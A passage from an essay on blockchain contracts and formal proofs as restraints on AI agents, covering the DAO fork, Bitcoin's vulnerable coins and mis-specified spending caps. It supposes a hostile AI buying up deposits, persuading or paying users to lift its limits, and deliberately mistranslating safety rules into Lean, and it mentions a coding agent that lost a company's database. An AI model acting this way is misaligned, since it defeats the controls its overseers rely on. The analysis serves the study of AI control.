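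In the long run, formal proofs favour defenders. If a contract provably never pays out more than its cap, even a very capable AI cannot find a transaction that makes it do so, provided that the blockchain runs the code correctly and any assumptions the proof makes about other contracts are true. Contracts already in use are harder to protect, since many have no proof and nobody can change them. Omohundro cites a review's prediction that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

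### Users who rewrite the ledger

Ethereum's users had time to respond to the DAO attack because the contract's rules kept the stolen ether in place for several weeks. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, 87% supported a rescue, although most owners didn't take part. On 20 July 2016, 33 days after the attack, most of the network switched to software that moved the money to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the coins.

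A change of rules that splits a blockchain in this way is called a fork. It gives people a defence that doesn't depend on mathematics. If a hostile AI bought two-thirds of Ethereum's deposits, everyone else could agree to use a copy of the ledger that left out those deposits, and the AI would have spent over $100 billion on coins that few people accepted. The threat of a fork might deter an attacker that wanted to keep its money.

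But a fork takes weeks to organise, while an agent can spend money in seconds. A fork also can't reverse anything outside the ledger. If the AI has already rented servers and trained a model on them, the new ledger can return the payment but can't undo the training.

People who can agree to remove an AI's coins can also agree to remove its spending limits, so the same power weakens the ledger as a restraint. An AI could try to persuade or pay them. The dispute Bitcoin's users already face over vulnerable coins shows how this influence might work. About 6.26 million bitcoins, or 31% of the supply, are at addresses whose public keys are visible, so these coins would be the easiest to steal if the signatures failed. Many owners can move their coins to safer addresses, but nobody can move coins whose keys are lost, which Drake estimates make up 10% to 12% of all bitcoins.

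Users could freeze the lost coins through a fork before anyone can break the keys, or leave them for whoever breaks the keys first. A fork would give every holder coins on both versions, and market prices would determine which version counted as Bitcoin. Drake points out that a very large holder could change the outcome by selling their coins on the version they disliked. An AI with enough coins could do the same without breaking either ledger's rules.

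### A proved budget that measures the wrong thing

Even if the cryptography, the deposits, the code and the users all hold up, the contract enforces only what somebody wrote down. Suppose a company wants its agent to use no more than 250 chip-hours a day. Chips cost $2 an hour, so it writes a contract with the rule that in any 24 hours

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ $500

where the a's are the payments in that period. An AI then proves in Lean that no sequence of requests can break the rule.

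A month later, an approved seller cuts its price to 50 cents. The agent can now buy 1,000 chip-hours a day, four times what the company intended, and the proof is still valid. The company could write the limit in chip-hours instead, but the contract would then depend on the seller to report them correctly.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that somebody has to choose the right specification. They would have humans do this, with AI helping to make sure that nothing important is missing. Omohundro argues that provable contracts can impose "any constraint that can be precisely stated", but concedes that stating the rules for each field will take enormous effort. AI can translate ordinary manuals into formal language, though the formal version is typically four to ten times longer.

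People still have to trust the translation into formal language. If an AI turns a safety manual into Lean and gets one definition wrong, by accident or on purpose, the checker will accept proofs about the wrong rule. People can prevent this only by reading the formal version closely, which is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis but much harder for the safety of a machine that makes DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro would allow such a machine to run only with a proof of safety. The rule would need a formal model of which sequences endanger people, and a proof would show only that a sequence was safe according to that model.

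They suggest starting with narrower goals, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which they consider quite easy to specify. PocketOS's cloud provider could have met that specification and still lost the company's database, because the coding agent was using a valid access token.
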